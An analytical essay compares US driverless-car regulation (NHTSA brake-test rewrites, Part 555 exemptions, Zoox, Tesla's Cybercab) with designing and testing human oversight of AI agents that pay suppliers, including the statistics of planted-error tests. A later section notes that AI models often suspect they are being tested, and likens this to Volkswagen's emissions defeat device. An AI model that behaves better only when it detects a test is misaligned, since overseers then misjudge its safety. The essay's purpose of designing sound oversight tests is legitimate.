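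| Performance | The company's controls must stop at least 95% of the wrong payments that an independent tester plants, and may delay no more than 2% of correct payments beyond one working day. |
| Management | The company must identify how the agent could make a wrong payment, introduce controls, measure how many errors they catch, correct weaknesses and keep records for the regulator. |

The design version is the easiest to understand. A small company can comply without hiring a specialist, and an inspector can see whether the screen exists. But the company also complies if its employee approves everything without reading it. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands put to them, which would not have violated a design rule. The company must also keep paying the employee even if software does the job better.

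Under the performance version, the company can use a clerk, software or both. Without the limit on delays, controls that block every payment would pass. Testing accounts for most of the cost. If the tester plants only 20 wrong payments, a company passes by stopping 19 of them. Controls that catch only 85% of errors would pass this test about 18% of the time, while controls that catch exactly 95% would fail it about 26% of the time. Planting 400 errors would almost always expose the weaker controls, but a company that makes 50 payments a month could hardly run such a test. The tester also has to decide which errors to plant and how to weight them, because counting them equally would give a €20 mistake the same weight as a €200,000 fraud.

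The management version can catch errors that neither the lawmakers nor the tester anticipated, but it can also produce impressive paperwork with little effect on safety. A regulator needs people who understand agents to tell the difference, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can readily supply them. The meat rule lets the regulator take its own samples, and lawmakers could similarly let the regulator for agents plant a few wrong payments as a test.

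A performance requirement suits payments better than most agent work, because a company can usually check afterwards whether it paid the right supplier the right amount. No comparable measure exists for an agent that writes software, answers email and books travel. Companies use such agents in very different ways, and the technology changes within months. Those conditions favour a management requirement, as they do for automated driving.

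Some human roles don't fit either performance or management requirements. California requires a clinician to decide whether to refuse treatment, partly so that a licensed person bears responsibility. Catching a high share of errors cannot replace that responsibility, so lawmakers who want to keep it have to specify who makes the decision, which is a design requirement.

### What frameworks for agents choose

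The frameworks that governments and standards bodies were developing in 2026 lean towards management requirements. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January, advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before use, limit its access to tools and data, make particular people accountable, test the agent and monitor it in use. It also includes a design element. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, but lets each organisation choose the checkpoints. It warns about automation bias and recommends auditing whether human oversight works.

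The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate AI companies, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, shared protocols that let agents work together, and research into agents' security and identity. Its early work deals with how a system can verify which agent is acting and what it is allowed to do. This could help confirm authority, which is one function of a person who approves payments, but it would do much less to catch an authorised agent that pays the wrong invoice.

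The European Union has binding rules but depends on standards to fill in the detail. The AI Act sets management requirements for providers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks and quality throughout a system's life. It also requires them to make effective human oversight possible. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards that explain how to meet these requirements. Once the Commission publishes the reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Whoever drafts the standard on human oversight therefore has great influence over what "effective" means in practice.

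The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for that work, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Council of the EU gave final approval to the delay on 29 June 2026, so the duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The same article questions whether the approach suits agents at all. It argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, whereas an agent adapts and takes on new tasks. The Act's performance measures, such as accuracy and consistency, were also designed for systems that produce separate outputs and are poorly suited to long sequences of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that industry's role in writing the standards, and the discretion the standards leave to providers, could weaken the limits on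 agents.

The concern about stability is a better argument against a single assessment before release than against management requirements, which can make a company reassess an agent whenever its tools or tasks change. The concern about discretion is harder to answer. Neither the AI Act nor Singapore's framework sets a minimum share of an agent's errors that oversight must catch, so a company can follow a sound process and still decide for itself how much failure to accept.

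## Rewriting tests that need a human to run them

A minimum catch rate for human oversight is useful only if there is an agreed way to measure it. NHTSA has a similar problem with the brakes of driverless cars. It can keep the required stopping distance, but the official test starts with a person pressing a pedal.

NHTSA's June 2026 brake proposal rewrites that test. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist, explains the changes in *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation* (2026), an article for Automotive Testing Technology International. He notes that the proposal is the first of NHTSA's five in which removing hardware changes how testers measure a car's physical performance.

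### The same distance from a new starting point

NHTSA calls stopping distance the standard's "primary safety purpose" and would not change the limits. A car with cold brakes must still stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. For a car with hot brakes, the eCFR text requires at least one of two stops from the same speed to be within 89 metres. To heat the brakes, the tester slows the car from 120 to 60 km/h 15 times, once every 45 seconds, and then immediately begins the hot stops.

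The proposal changes how the tester applies the brakes and where the measurement begins. The table combines the current rule with Crowell & Moring's and Sidley's summaries of the proposal.

| Part of the test | Car with a brake pedal | Car without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Limit with cold brakes | 70 m | 70 m |
| Limit with hot brakes | 89 m | 89 m |
| Service brake control | The pedal | The part that turns an electronic command into braking |
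| Start of the stopping distance | Force reaches the pedal | The driving system transmits the command to brake |
| Braking input | Pedal force, up to 500 newtons | An input that the manufacturer specifies |

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. Its electronics take 0.2 seconds to pass the command to the brakes, and the car then stops in 68 metres. The car passes if the tester measures from when the brakes begin to move, but fails if the tester measures from the command, because the 5.6 metres it travels during the delay bring the total to 73.6 metres.

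The delay also affects how strong the brakes must be. For a car that travels *s* metres while slowing from *v* metres per second to a standstill, the average deceleration is:

*a* = *v*² / 2*s*

Stopping from 27.8 metres per second in 70 metres requires an average deceleration of about 5.5 metres per second squared. If the car travels 5.6 of those metres before it starts to slow, the average over the rest must be about 6.0. Measuring the stopping distance from the command makes the manufacturer responsible for that delay.

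According to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA considers the two starting points functionally equivalent. That seems reasonable, since a pedal's linkage also takes time to act and the current test counts that time. But a command may pass through several computers before it reaches the brakes. Unless the final rule specifies which transmission counts, a manufacturer could start measuring at the last computer and leave out the delay in the earlier ones.

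Sidley reports that the proposal would also correct old typographical errors in the temperature and pedal-force limits. The eCFR gives the force for the cold test as "≤65N" and "≤500N", both upper limits. The 65 newtons must have been meant as a minimum, because a tester who took both limits literally could never press harder than about 15 pounds.

### What counts as braking hard

The current standard requires the tester to stop the car in the shortest possible distance without pressing the brake pedal with more than 500 newtons of force. For a panic stop in a car without a pedal, the test could instead command a target deceleration, a braking torque, or a position for the brake actuator. Shete reports that the industry has not agreed on which command to use and that NHTSA would leave the choice to each manufacturer.

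A manufacturer is unlikely to choose a weak signal, because its car would then stop later and might fail. A more serious risk is that the manufacturer specifies a harder stop than its software would ever command on the road. Many driverless systems brake gently for passengers' comfort, so a car could pass the test with a command its software never uses. To prevent this, NHTSA could require the test input to match the one the software sends in a real emergency.

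The hot-brake test is harder to rewrite. Brakes lose grip as they heat up, so the same push on the pedal slows the car less. To measure this loss, called fade, the standard limits the average pedal force in the first hot stop to the average force used in the car's best cold stop. The car must then achieve at least 60% of the deceleration it managed when cold. A car that barely passed the cold test therefore has a lower deceleration target than one with excellent cold brakes, but the 89-metre limit on stopping distance applies to both.

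Software that maintains a set deceleration can hide brake fade, because when the brakes grip less, it raises the pressure until the car slows as fast as before. Shete asks whether the tester should leave this compensation on or switch it off to examine the hardware alone, but the proposal does not answer the question.

The software will be running when the car carries passengers, so a test with it switched off would not show how the car performs in use. But a braking system that is already using nearly all its available pressure may have little left for the next stop, and a test that measures only stopping distance would not reveal this.

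Drivers also compensate for fade by pressing harder, so the existing procedure offers a model for a compromise. The first hot stop exposes the fade by limiting how hard the driver can press, while the second allows up to 500 newtons to show how well the car can stop when the driver presses harder. NHTSA could preserve both measurements by holding brake pressure to the cold-stop level in the first stop and letting the software compensate in the second.

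A laboratory has to be able to send whichever signal NHTSA accepts. For an ordinary car, it needs a force sensor on the pedal and someone to press the pedal. If the car has no pedal, Shete expects independent laboratories to need the manufacturer's private list of what each electronic message means, so that they can send commands over the car's internal network. NHTSA would then need the manufacturer's help to check its certification of the car.

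### Running the tests without a pedal or a wheel

NHTSA (2019) asked the public how it could test cars without manual controls. The Virginia Tech researchers considered six methods. A person could drive the car with temporary controls, a script could send it commands, or testers could watch the car drive normally. Testers could also rely on technical documents, a simulation, or a similar car with ordinary controls. For the fourth volume of their study, Stowe and colleagues tried the first two methods on real vehicles.

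Their test vehicle was a 2013 Cadillac SRX, modified to let a computer steer, accelerate, brake and change gear. For the human-controlled runs, they put a video-game steering wheel and pedals at the front passenger seat. For the scripted runs, they gave the computer a target deceleration of 5.5 metres per second squared, since there was no pedal force to specify. They compared both methods with ordinary driving, in normal conditions, with the engine off and with the antilock brakes disabled.

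In trials at reduced speed, the script stopped the car most consistently. The standard deviation of its stopping times was at most 3% of the average, compared with 8% for both the ordinary and the temporary controls. The game pedals gave no resistance, so the driver could not feel how hard the car was braking. When a professional driver used them at full speed, the deceleration rose from 4 to 6 metres per second squared during the stop, but it stayed close to 5 with the car's own pedal.

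A target of 5.5 is enough to meet the limit, but Stowe and colleagues point out that it may not show the car's shortest possible stopping distance. It would therefore be a poor substitute for the best effort the standard requires.

The researchers also worked with three companies developing driverless vehicles. One tested its vehicle with a script and with a handheld remote control. Under remote control, the vehicle took about 50% longer to stop than it did with the script in one run and about 50% less time in another. In the slower run, the vehicle had started to slow before the operator braked hard. Measured from the hard braking, its stopping time was similar to the script's, so much of the apparent difference came from when the timing started.

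The brake standard also requires a car to stop with parts of the system broken, and these tests caused the most trouble. A laboratory usually introduces the fault before the run, and the driver ignores the warning light and sets off. Software that detects a brake fault may prevent the car from moving, which is sensible on the road but makes the test impossible to run as written.

Two of the companies avoided this problem by introducing the fault during the run. The company with the remote control used a wireless switch to cut power to the main brake computer just after braking began. The backup took over in less than a tenth of a second, and the vehicle hardly slowed in that time. The other company introduced its faults through software just before the brakes came on, using a test interface that its normal vehicles do not have.

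In some of these tests, the vehicles stopped sooner with a fault than without one. The companies had set the main brakes to balance stopping power against comfort, while the backup just braked hard. The standard allows a longer distance for stops with a fault, at 168 metres with failed power brakes compared with 70 when everything works. For these vehicles, the old test mainly confirms that the backup switches on. Stowe and colleagues report that these results raised doubts in later discussions with industry and NHTSA about whether the faults listed in the standard are still the right ones to test.

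The third company was building a removable set of controls, including a steering wheel and pedals, that would feel like those of a normal car. With them, a laboratory could follow the current procedures almost unchanged. The controls were not yet fully connected to the vehicle's electronics, so the company could demonstrate hard braking but not run the official tests. Such a connection can also give hackers a way in. A manufacturer could fit it only to test vehicles, but then NHTSA would be testing a slightly different vehicle from the one the public rides in.

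The stability test had to be translated differently because it specifies the angle of the steering wheel. In the main manoeuvre, a machine turns the wheel sharply one way and then the other, and the car must stop rotating soon afterwards. The researchers instead tried measuring the angle of the road wheels and the movement of the steering rack, which is the bar that turns them. They converted each measurement into an equivalent steering-wheel angle and compared how the car rotated. An industry partner also ran the manoeuvre with stability control on and off, which was a useful check because a good test should give different results in the two cases.

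Stowe and colleagues concluded that testers could use their methods to run a representative sample of NHTSA's test procedures, but would probably need manufacturers' help for now. Scripts are attractive because they are repeatable, though somebody still has to verify that the scripted car behaves like the one on sale.

### What a stopping test leaves out

NHTSA says its proposal is meant to ensure that automated vehicles can "physically stop when commanded", not that the software gives the command at the right time. If the software recognises a stopped lorry one second late at 100 km/h, the car travels an extra 27.8 metres, or 40% of the permitted stopping distance, before the test would start measuring.

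The brake test is still worth having, because a car that decides to brake in time can still crash if its brakes are weak. Testing the brakes separately from the decisions also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a car hits something, investigators can check whether the command came too late or the brakes responded too weakly.

### Planting errors to test oversight

The same separation helps in testing an oversight control for an AI agent, meaning whatever can stop the agent's actions from taking effect. For the agent that pays suppliers, the control might be a clerk, a checking program or both. If a tester waited for the agent to make mistakes, the results would depend on both the agent and the control, and they would take a long time to collect. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the company would have to make about 300,000 payments to produce 300 wrong ones, and it might never discover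 some of them.

The tester can instead plant known errors, such as a duplicate invoice, a payment above the agreed price or a genuine-looking bill with a new bank account. The tester feeds them in where the agent's requests reach the control, much as a laboratory sends a braking command straight to the actuator. The clerk should not know which requests are planted. A separate safeguard must cancel any that get through, so that no real money goes to the wrong place.

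The simplest result is the share of planted errors that the control stops. The tester also has to count the correct payments that the control blocks or delays.

Time also matters for a control that lets the agent act and intervenes afterwards, and, as with brakes, the point from which it is measured can mislead. Suppose an agent that makes 20 payments a minute begins sending them to the wrong account. The monitoring software takes three minutes to raise an alarm, and a manager stops the agent one minute later. The agent makes 80 wrong payments over those four minutes, but a test that starts timing at the alarm would record a one-minute response and only 20 wrong payments.

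The measurement should end when payments stop leaving the company, not when the manager presses the button, because payments already in a queue may still go out. The tester should also report the slowest responses, since an average of two minutes could hide a night when nobody answered for six hours.

A test of oversight has to count every miss, so it would be a mistake to copy the brake test's rule that a car needs only one good stop out of six in the cold test. The rule makes sense for cars because a poor stop may be the test driver's fault and the aim is to find out what the car can do. But if a clerk had to catch only one of six wrong payments to pass, a clerk who catches only half of all wrong payments would pass about 98% of the time.

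The fault tests are a more useful model. A tester could switch off the checking program, or run the test while the usual clerk is on holiday, and see whether payments wait or go through unchecked. The tester should also look for routes around the control. Many Claude Code users, for example, work in a mode that skips permission checks, and a high catch rate in the approval queue doesn't account for actions that never enter it.

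Like the stopping test, even a well-designed test of this kind shows only whether the control can stop a bad action. To estimate how many wrong payments will get through, a company also needs to know how often the agent will attempt them.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose that a control misses a proportion *p* of bad actions, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. The chance that it catches all 300 planted errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5%:

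(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If the control missed 1% or more of bad actions, it would get a perfect score no more than about 5% of the time. A perfect score therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. By the same reasoning, driverless cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

If the control misses three of the 300, the observed miss rate is 1%, but the upper limit rises to about 2.6%. Bringing the limit back down to 1% with three misses would take about 775 trials. Under a law that required controls to catch at least 95% of wrong payments, a control could pass with up to eight misses in 300, because the upper limit would still be below 5% at the same confidence level.

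These figures hold only if the company fixes the number of trials in advance and reports every attempt. A control with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. If the company repeats the test ten times and submits the best result, the chance of at least one run without a miss rises to about 40%.

It is also easy to run trials that are not independent. Three hundred copies of the same forged invoice amount to little more than one trial of a checking program, because a program that catches the first will usually catch the rest. When people do the checking, one error can make them more alert for the next, as in the trial by Dissanayake and colleagues. The tester therefore needs to vary the errors and leave long, irregular gaps between them.

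Long gaps between planted errors make the test slow. A company that makes 50 payments a month and plants five errors among them would need five years to plant 300. It could plant more each month, but if a third of the invoices are forged, the clerk will soon expect forgeries. A vendor that sells the same checking program to many companies can test it once for all of them. But clerks work under different conditions at each company, so a small company may have to accept a less certain figure for its own staff.

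The result also applies only to the kinds of error the tester planted. A control that stops 300 duplicate invoices might miss the first forged supplier email. Separate results for each kind of error would be more informative, but each would need its own large sample to be as precise.

### When the agent changes or suspects a test

A brake test can remain valid for years because the manufacturer keeps building cars with the same parts. An agent may behave differently after its next update, which could arrive within weeks. Driverless cars also receive updates that could change how they brake. But an update to an agent can change which errors it makes and how persuasively it explains them, so the clerk's job can change even if the approval screen stays the same.

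Repeating 300 trials after every monthly update would mean 3,600 planted errors a year. A checking program could process them quickly, but clerks could not without neglecting their other work. The company could run the full set on the program after each update and plant a few errors for the clerks every week. It would also have to keep adding errors based on recent incidents, because a fixed set would gradually come to test the control against mistakes the agent no longer makes.

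Unlike brakes, agents may also suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI models often do. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would make an agent look safer than it is.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn on their pollution controls fully only during the test. Engineers had to write that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

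Planting errors directly in the approval queue avoids part of the problem, because the result does not depend on how the agent behaves. This works when the checker is a clerk or a program with fixed rules. But an AI checker may detect that the planted invoices look too tidy or all come from suppliers with no history, and examine them more strictly than real ones.

Testers can make planted errors harder to recognise as tests by adapting real mistakes and mixing them with live work. They can also compare the results with errors found later, for instance through supplier complaints or an audit of a random sample of approved payments. If the control catches 99% of planted errors but auditors keep finding wrong payments that it approved, the planted errors may be too easy to catch or to recognise as tests.

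## Granting exemptions while the rules are being rewritten

NHTSA began looking for outdated clauses in 2015 and was still proposing amendments in 2026. In the meantime, a company that builds a car without a brake pedal can ask for a temporary exemption, which lets it deploy a limited number of noncompliant vehicles for a limited time and under conditions. Exemptions can also help the regulator write the new rule, because they produce evidence about vehicles that could not otherwise legally carry the public.

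### Two kinds of exemption

Section 30113 of the Safety Act, which NHTSA applies through regulations known as Part 555, is for vehicles that a company wants to sell or use commercially. An applicant must rely on at least one of four grounds, which NHTSA sets out in its July 2026 notice on the exemption process:

- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
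- The exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply.

Under the overall-safety ground, NHTSA compares whole vehicles, so a manufacturer doesn't have to match every requirement. Whatever the ground, NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Act. It has to publish the application, invite comments and publish its decision. Except in hardship cases, the Act limits an exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period and to two years, though a manufacturer can apply to renew it.

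Section 30114 allows exemptions for research, demonstrations and a few other purposes, such as racing and display. NHTSA decides these requests by letter, without a public comment period, and the Act sets no limit on the number of vehicles. Between 2016 and 2025 the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles under this section. It offered no similar exemption for American-built vehicles until April 2025 because its regulations under the section covered only imports. Until then, a company that built prototypes in California had a harder route onto American roads than one that imported them.

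### Eight years of applications

| Applicant and vehicle | Applied | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Cruise AV | January 2018 | Withdrawn in 2020 | Over two years |
| Nuro, R2 delivery vehicle | October 2018 | Granted in February 2020 | 15 months |
| General Motors, Origin | February 2022 | Withdrawn in 2024 | Over two years |
| Zoox robotaxi, demonstration | June 2025 | Granted in August 2025 | 2 months |
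| Zoox robotaxi, commercial service | August 2025 | Granted in July 2026 | 11 months |

NHTSA took 14 months just to publish General Motors' first petition for comment, and it never ruled on either of the company's two petitions. The petitions failed partly because of these slow reviews and partly because General Motors' plans changed. The company replaced its first design with the Origin, a purpose-built shuttle. Its Cruise subsidiary then halted driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and General Motors shelved the Origin the following year. Even so, a review is of little use if it outlasts the product. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Ford withdrew a petition that had also waited for years.

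Nuro had an easier case. Its vehicle carried groceries and parcels but no people, so NHTSA did not have to consider how well it would protect passengers in a crash. It was also a low-speed vehicle, a class that is limited to 25 mph and has to meet far fewer requirements. NHTSA exempted it from having mirrors and a windscreen and from part of the rule on rear-view cameras.

Zoox began without an exemption, announcing in July 2022 that it had certified its robotaxi, which has no manual controls, as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA (2025) later called the company "an outlier in the industry" for doing this. The agency ordered Zoox to explain the certification in September 2022, opened a formal audit in March 2023 and inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024 it sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent breaches.

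Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption the following June. In its letter, *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company maintained that it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It also suggested that NHTSA could settle the matter by reinterpreting the standards, as the agency had done in part for Google in 2016. NHTSA insisted on an exemption. It granted one on 4 August 2025, required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied, and closed the audit. Zoox had relied on a disputed certificate for about three years, and NHTSA's closing summary mentions no fine.

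Under the demonstration exemption, Zoox could carry passengers but not charge them. It applied for a commercial exemption 18 days later, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* requested comments on the application in March 2026 and drew 120 responses. NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July, five days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire. The commercial exemption was the first for paid service in a robotaxi without manual controls.

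In its notice of the grant, NHTSA (2026) accepted that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complies. It waived certain requirements in eight standards, covering windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, protection from interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. According to Carrier Management, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the vehicle's systems exceeded the requirements of the waived standards, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

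By then NHTSA had proposed amendments to three of the eight standards and announced plans to update four more. It expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes. However, NHTSA's July announcement does not list the standard on window glass, so a vehicle like Zoox's might still need an exemption for it. The same announcement made vehicles built before an exemption is granted eligible for commercial exemptions. This removes a reason to delay production during a review, but it also lets a company build a fleet first and then argue for permission to use it.

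### Conditions that NHTSA can change

NHTSA's (2025) demonstration letter to Zoox set 28 conditions. Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation, supplied performance figures and met with the agency. The vehicles had to stay on approved roads, where the speed limit was at most 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas. They could not operate in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke.

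Many of the conditions required Zoox to report information. It had one business day to report a crash or an injury, and five business days to report a traffic citation, an unexpected lane departure, or a vehicle that stopped in a traffic lane and could not proceed without outside help for more than two minutes. Every month it had to report hard braking, connections lost for more than 15 seconds and unplanned help from a person, along with the miles each vehicle had driven.

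The June 2026 incident showed that the ban on operating in heavy smoke could not make the software recognise smoke. The reporting conditions were more useful, since NHTSA learned of the incident through them within five days.

The commercial exemption has similar requirements. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, adds that Zoox must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases and publish maps of where its vehicles operate. The company may charge fares if state and local authorities agree, but it may not sell the vehicles to the public.

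The main change is in how NHTSA sets the conditions. It used to attach few conditions to commercial exemptions, and those stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Zoox's grant instead permanently requires the company to follow "operational authorizations", which are letters that NHTSA can replace. The first letter came with the grant, so service could begin immediately. Zoox can request a new letter to expand, and NHTSA can narrow, suspend or revoke the permission if a problem appears.

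NHTSA (2025) gave its reasons in a June 2025 letter. Because automated driving software changes constantly, the agency had struggled to write fixed conditions that would suit a vehicle for its whole life. That effort and long exchanges with applicants over missing information had prolonged reviews. Adjustable conditions would let reviewers concentrate on what the vehicle can do now. NHTSA predicted that most decisions would take months rather than years. The Zoox decision took eleven months, which fits that prediction, though a single case is little evidence.

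A drawback of adjustable conditions is that the public comments on the application but not on the later letters that change the conditions. NHTSA has promised to publish the letters, but a move from quiet streets to motorways might affect other road users more than the original grant did. The agency could invite comments on large expansions and still keep the power to impose restrictions immediately.

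### Companies outside the exemption system

Exemption conditions apply only to companies that need an exemption. Waymo dominates the American robotaxi market with vehicles that don't need one because they still have steering wheels and pedals, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA therefore receives monthly hard-braking reports from Zoox because its vehicles lack a pedal, but has no equivalent condition to impose on Waymo's much larger fleet.

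AV STEP, the voluntary programme of reporting and independent assessment that NHTSA withdrew in June 2026, might have closed part of this gap. NHTSA (2025) proposed it on 15 January 2025. (Crowell & Moring's summary gives the year as 2026, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a carmakers' trade group, sent in its comments in March 2025.)

The Alliance complained about paperwork, and Crowell & Moring quote another industry group, the ACES Mobility Coalition, which objected that the proposal would impose new operating restrictions "without providing any meaningful regulatory or safety benefits." The National Safety Council, which wanted a compulsory programme, argued that unproven technology should not operate on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable. Commenters also disagreed about the role of the assessors and about whether federal oversight should replace state oversight.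 NHTSA said it was pursuing the same goals through faster exemptions and simpler crash reporting.

AV STEP gave companies too little reason to join. Companies whose cars had ordinary controls could already operate without it, and the others could apply for an exemption under Part 555. The conditions on Zoox's exemption include much of the reporting that industry had resisted in AV STEP, and Zoox accepted them because it could not charge fares without the exemption.

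Tesla is now testing whether a company can avoid that bargain. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the cars met all applicable standards. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit that NHTSA opened the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. One question in the audit is how far Tesla relied on the view that some standards do not apply to the car.

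A week later the agency sent Tesla a formal order with 21 requests to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports that failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost the company up to $139 million. He expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not cover a car that drives itself. The foot-control clause poses the same problem for that argument as it did for Google's in 2016.

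The order also asks whether Tesla used temporary controls when it certified the car. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, notes that this could conflict with a rule against disabling required safety equipment. One of the Virginia Tech researchers' industry partners was also building removable controls, but to help a laboratory test the vehicle, not to certify a car that will carry the public without them.

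Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply is a single sentence claiming that the whole file is confidential. Zoox also kept parts of its exemption application secret, but the public could read the rest and comment on it.

Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports NHTSA's position that the existing standards remain in force until it has finished rewriting them. But the Zoox audit took 29 months. If the Cybercab probe takes as long, it will end in February 2029, by which time NHTSA may well have removed the foot-control requirement for new cars. A company that certifies its cars and defends the certification later could then have operated throughout the period when the exemption process was supposed to limit it. For the process to work, the consequences of an invalid certificate have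 to be worse for a company than waiting for an exemption.

### What crash reports can show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies named in a standing order to report certain crashes, whether or not the companies need an exemption. Before then, the agency learned of crashes involving automated vehicles from the news, the police or companies that chose to report them.

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. By July 2026, NHTSA had counted seven investigations and seven recalls that the reports helped prompt, though its count does not separate the two kinds of system.

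These numbers are more useful for identifying problems to investigate than for comparing companies. A crash report does not establish that the software was at fault, because another driver may have hit the vehicle. The totals also do not account for distance driven. If one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports five in 1 million, the second has fewer crashes but two and a half times the crash rate. Zoox's exemption conditions avoid this problem by requiring the company to report mileage as well as incidents.

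Changes to the order also make trends hard to interpret. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes that had seldom led to follow-up, and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. These changes save work, but a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would not show that automated driving had become safer. The agency is now drafting a permanent regulation to replace the order.

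### How many vehicles to allow

Manufacturers have long wanted Congress to raise the limit of 2,500 vehicles. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise it in stages to 100,000 a year, but the Senate never passed the bill. A House draft in early 2026 proposed 90,000. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), another law firm's briefing, listed exemption reform among the aims of numerous bills pending in June. Baker Donelson later described efforts in Congress as apparently stalled. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

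The limit determines how much harm could follow if NHTSA wrongly finds that the vehicles are equally safe. If each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 drives 125 million miles. The human rate is about one death per 100 million miles, so software with twice that rate would cause about 1.25 extra deaths a year in that fleet, and about 45 in a fleet of 90,000.

A low limit on vehicles also restricts what anyone can learn about their safety. Zoox may deploy 2,500 vehicles in the first year and another 2,500 in the second. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they could cover at most 375 million miles by July 2028, only slightly more than the 300 million death-free miles needed to compare them with human drivers. At any realistic pace of production, they would fall well short.

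The number of vehicles is a rough measure of risk, because a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year counts the same as a robotaxi that covers 50,000. Congress wrote the limit for cars that people would buy and drive, and has never adjusted it for fleets that operate all day.

### Supervised trials of AI

An AI agent usually needs no permission to start work. But where a law requires a person to take part, a company that wants to leave that person out needs something like an exemption. The nearest equivalent to an exemption is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision.

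The EU's AI Act required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox working by 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved the deadline back. In a sandbox, a company agrees a plan with the authority, receives guidance during the trial and gets a report at the end, which it can use as evidence that it complies. If it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, authorities will not fine it for breaching the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes.

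Unlike a vehicle exemption, a sandbox does not lift the Act's requirements, so it is a poor place to test whether one trained reviewer could confirm face matches as reliably as the two the Act requires. It is better suited to a company that intends to comply but does not know how.

The Act separately allows companies to test many high-risk systems in real conditions for six months, with one possible extension of six more. The people involved must generally consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition may be more useful for agents than a limit on numbers. An agent that drafts purchase orders for release the next morning could easily meet it, but one that sends instant payments could not, because the money may be gone before anyone objects.

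Utah's programme is closer to Part 555 because the state can relax its own rules for a particular company. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes injections, drugs for attention deficit disorder and painkillers that carry a risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class alone.

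Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence about renewals, which are a different task. The figure also measures how often the plans agreed, not whether they were right. Either the clinician or the software may have made the better choice in the four cases where the plans differed, and both may have made the same mistake in any of the other 496.

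The 250 reviews are more relevant, and the method for planted errors can be applied to them. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 independent renewals, Utah can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. That result would still be consistent with as many as 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals in that class. The calculation also assumes that the doctors would notice every error, which the studies of human review give reason to doubt. Utah could check this by including some unsuitable renewals among the 250.

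### What to limit instead of vehicles

A regulator who grants a trial has to limit something more closely tied to the harm than the number of agents. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent for an hour and then delete them, or have one copy do the work of a thousand, so a limit on the number would achieve little.

Actions are easy to count because software can log them, but companies can redefine what counts as one action. If a permit allows 1,000 payments a month, a company could combine 500 invoices into one batch and count the batch as a single payment. A limit on actions works best when each action has a fixed meaning outside the software, such as one prescription or one tenancy application.

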